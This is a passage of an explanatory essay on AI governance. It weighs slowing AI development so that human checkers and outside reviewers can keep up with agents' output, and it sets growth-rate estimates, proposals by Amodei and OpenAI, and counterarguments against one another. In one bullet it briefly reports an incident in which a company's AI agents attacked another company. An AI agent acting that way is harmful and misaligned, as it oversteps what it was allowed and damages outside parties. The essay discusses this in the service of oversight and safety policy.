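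**Slowing development.** This option limits how much work needs checking, while the other three try to increase the supply of checking. In addition to the embedded evaluators, Amodei's September essay proposed that companies coordinate on the pace of development and that countries cooperate too. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* also suggests slowing down. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, starts from the observation that AI moves far faster than political institutions, and calls for a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft.

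### How much slower, and at what cost?

If a laboratory's supply of checkers grows by 50% a year, and each checks as many results as before, the number of results it can fully check doubles about every 20 months. If agents' output would otherwise double every four months, holding it to that limit would cut its growth rate to a fifth. A two-week pause, like OpenAI's August pause in training models for release, would do much less, because output that doubles every four months grows by only about 8% in that time.

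The strongest reason to slow down is that, as Carlsmith notes, a laboratory may not get a second try if its argument for a model's safety is wrong. Slowing down also gives outside reviewers time to finish while their findings still matter, which did not quite happen with METR's nine-week review.

Opponents of slowing have several good arguments:

- **Rivals may not slow down.** A careful company that waits could lose its lead to a less careful one. OpenAI wants shared limits partly for this reason. It proposed that all developers show adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis published on December 1. The proposal leaves open where the first threshold lies and how to pass it.
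- **A pause can stop safety research too.** After the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents attacked another company, OpenAI paused many research workloads until it could move them to more secure systems. It had to give safety work priority in the move to get it going again, and reported significant costs and delays.
- **Better models may be better checkers.** The newest AI reviewers find far more errors than those of a year or two ago. If that continues, slowing the models also slows one of the main ways to check them.
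- **Waiting does not create checkers.** A year's delay helps only if somebody uses the year to train experts, build tests or open up access.
- **Slowing has to be enforced.** Outsiders would need to confirm that a rival had really slowed down, which takes checkers as well.

The argument about better models is weaker than it looks for the most important checks. The reviewers that improved fastest were finding errors in text, and there is still little evidence that AI can judge whether a safety test supports a claim. The argument about rivals is harder to answer, and it applies most strongly to a general slowdown by one company acting alone.

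A narrower rule would cause less delay. A laboratory could let agents run as many cheap experiments as it liked, and hold back only a training run or release whose safety evidence no competent person had examined. In the example laboratory, the checks on the next training recipe leave the five checkers 70 hours a week for safety tests, and the laboratory would still lose time whenever those tests needed more. An outsider would also need to confirm that it was holding back the right decisions, because the laboratory itself chooses which results count as safety evidence.
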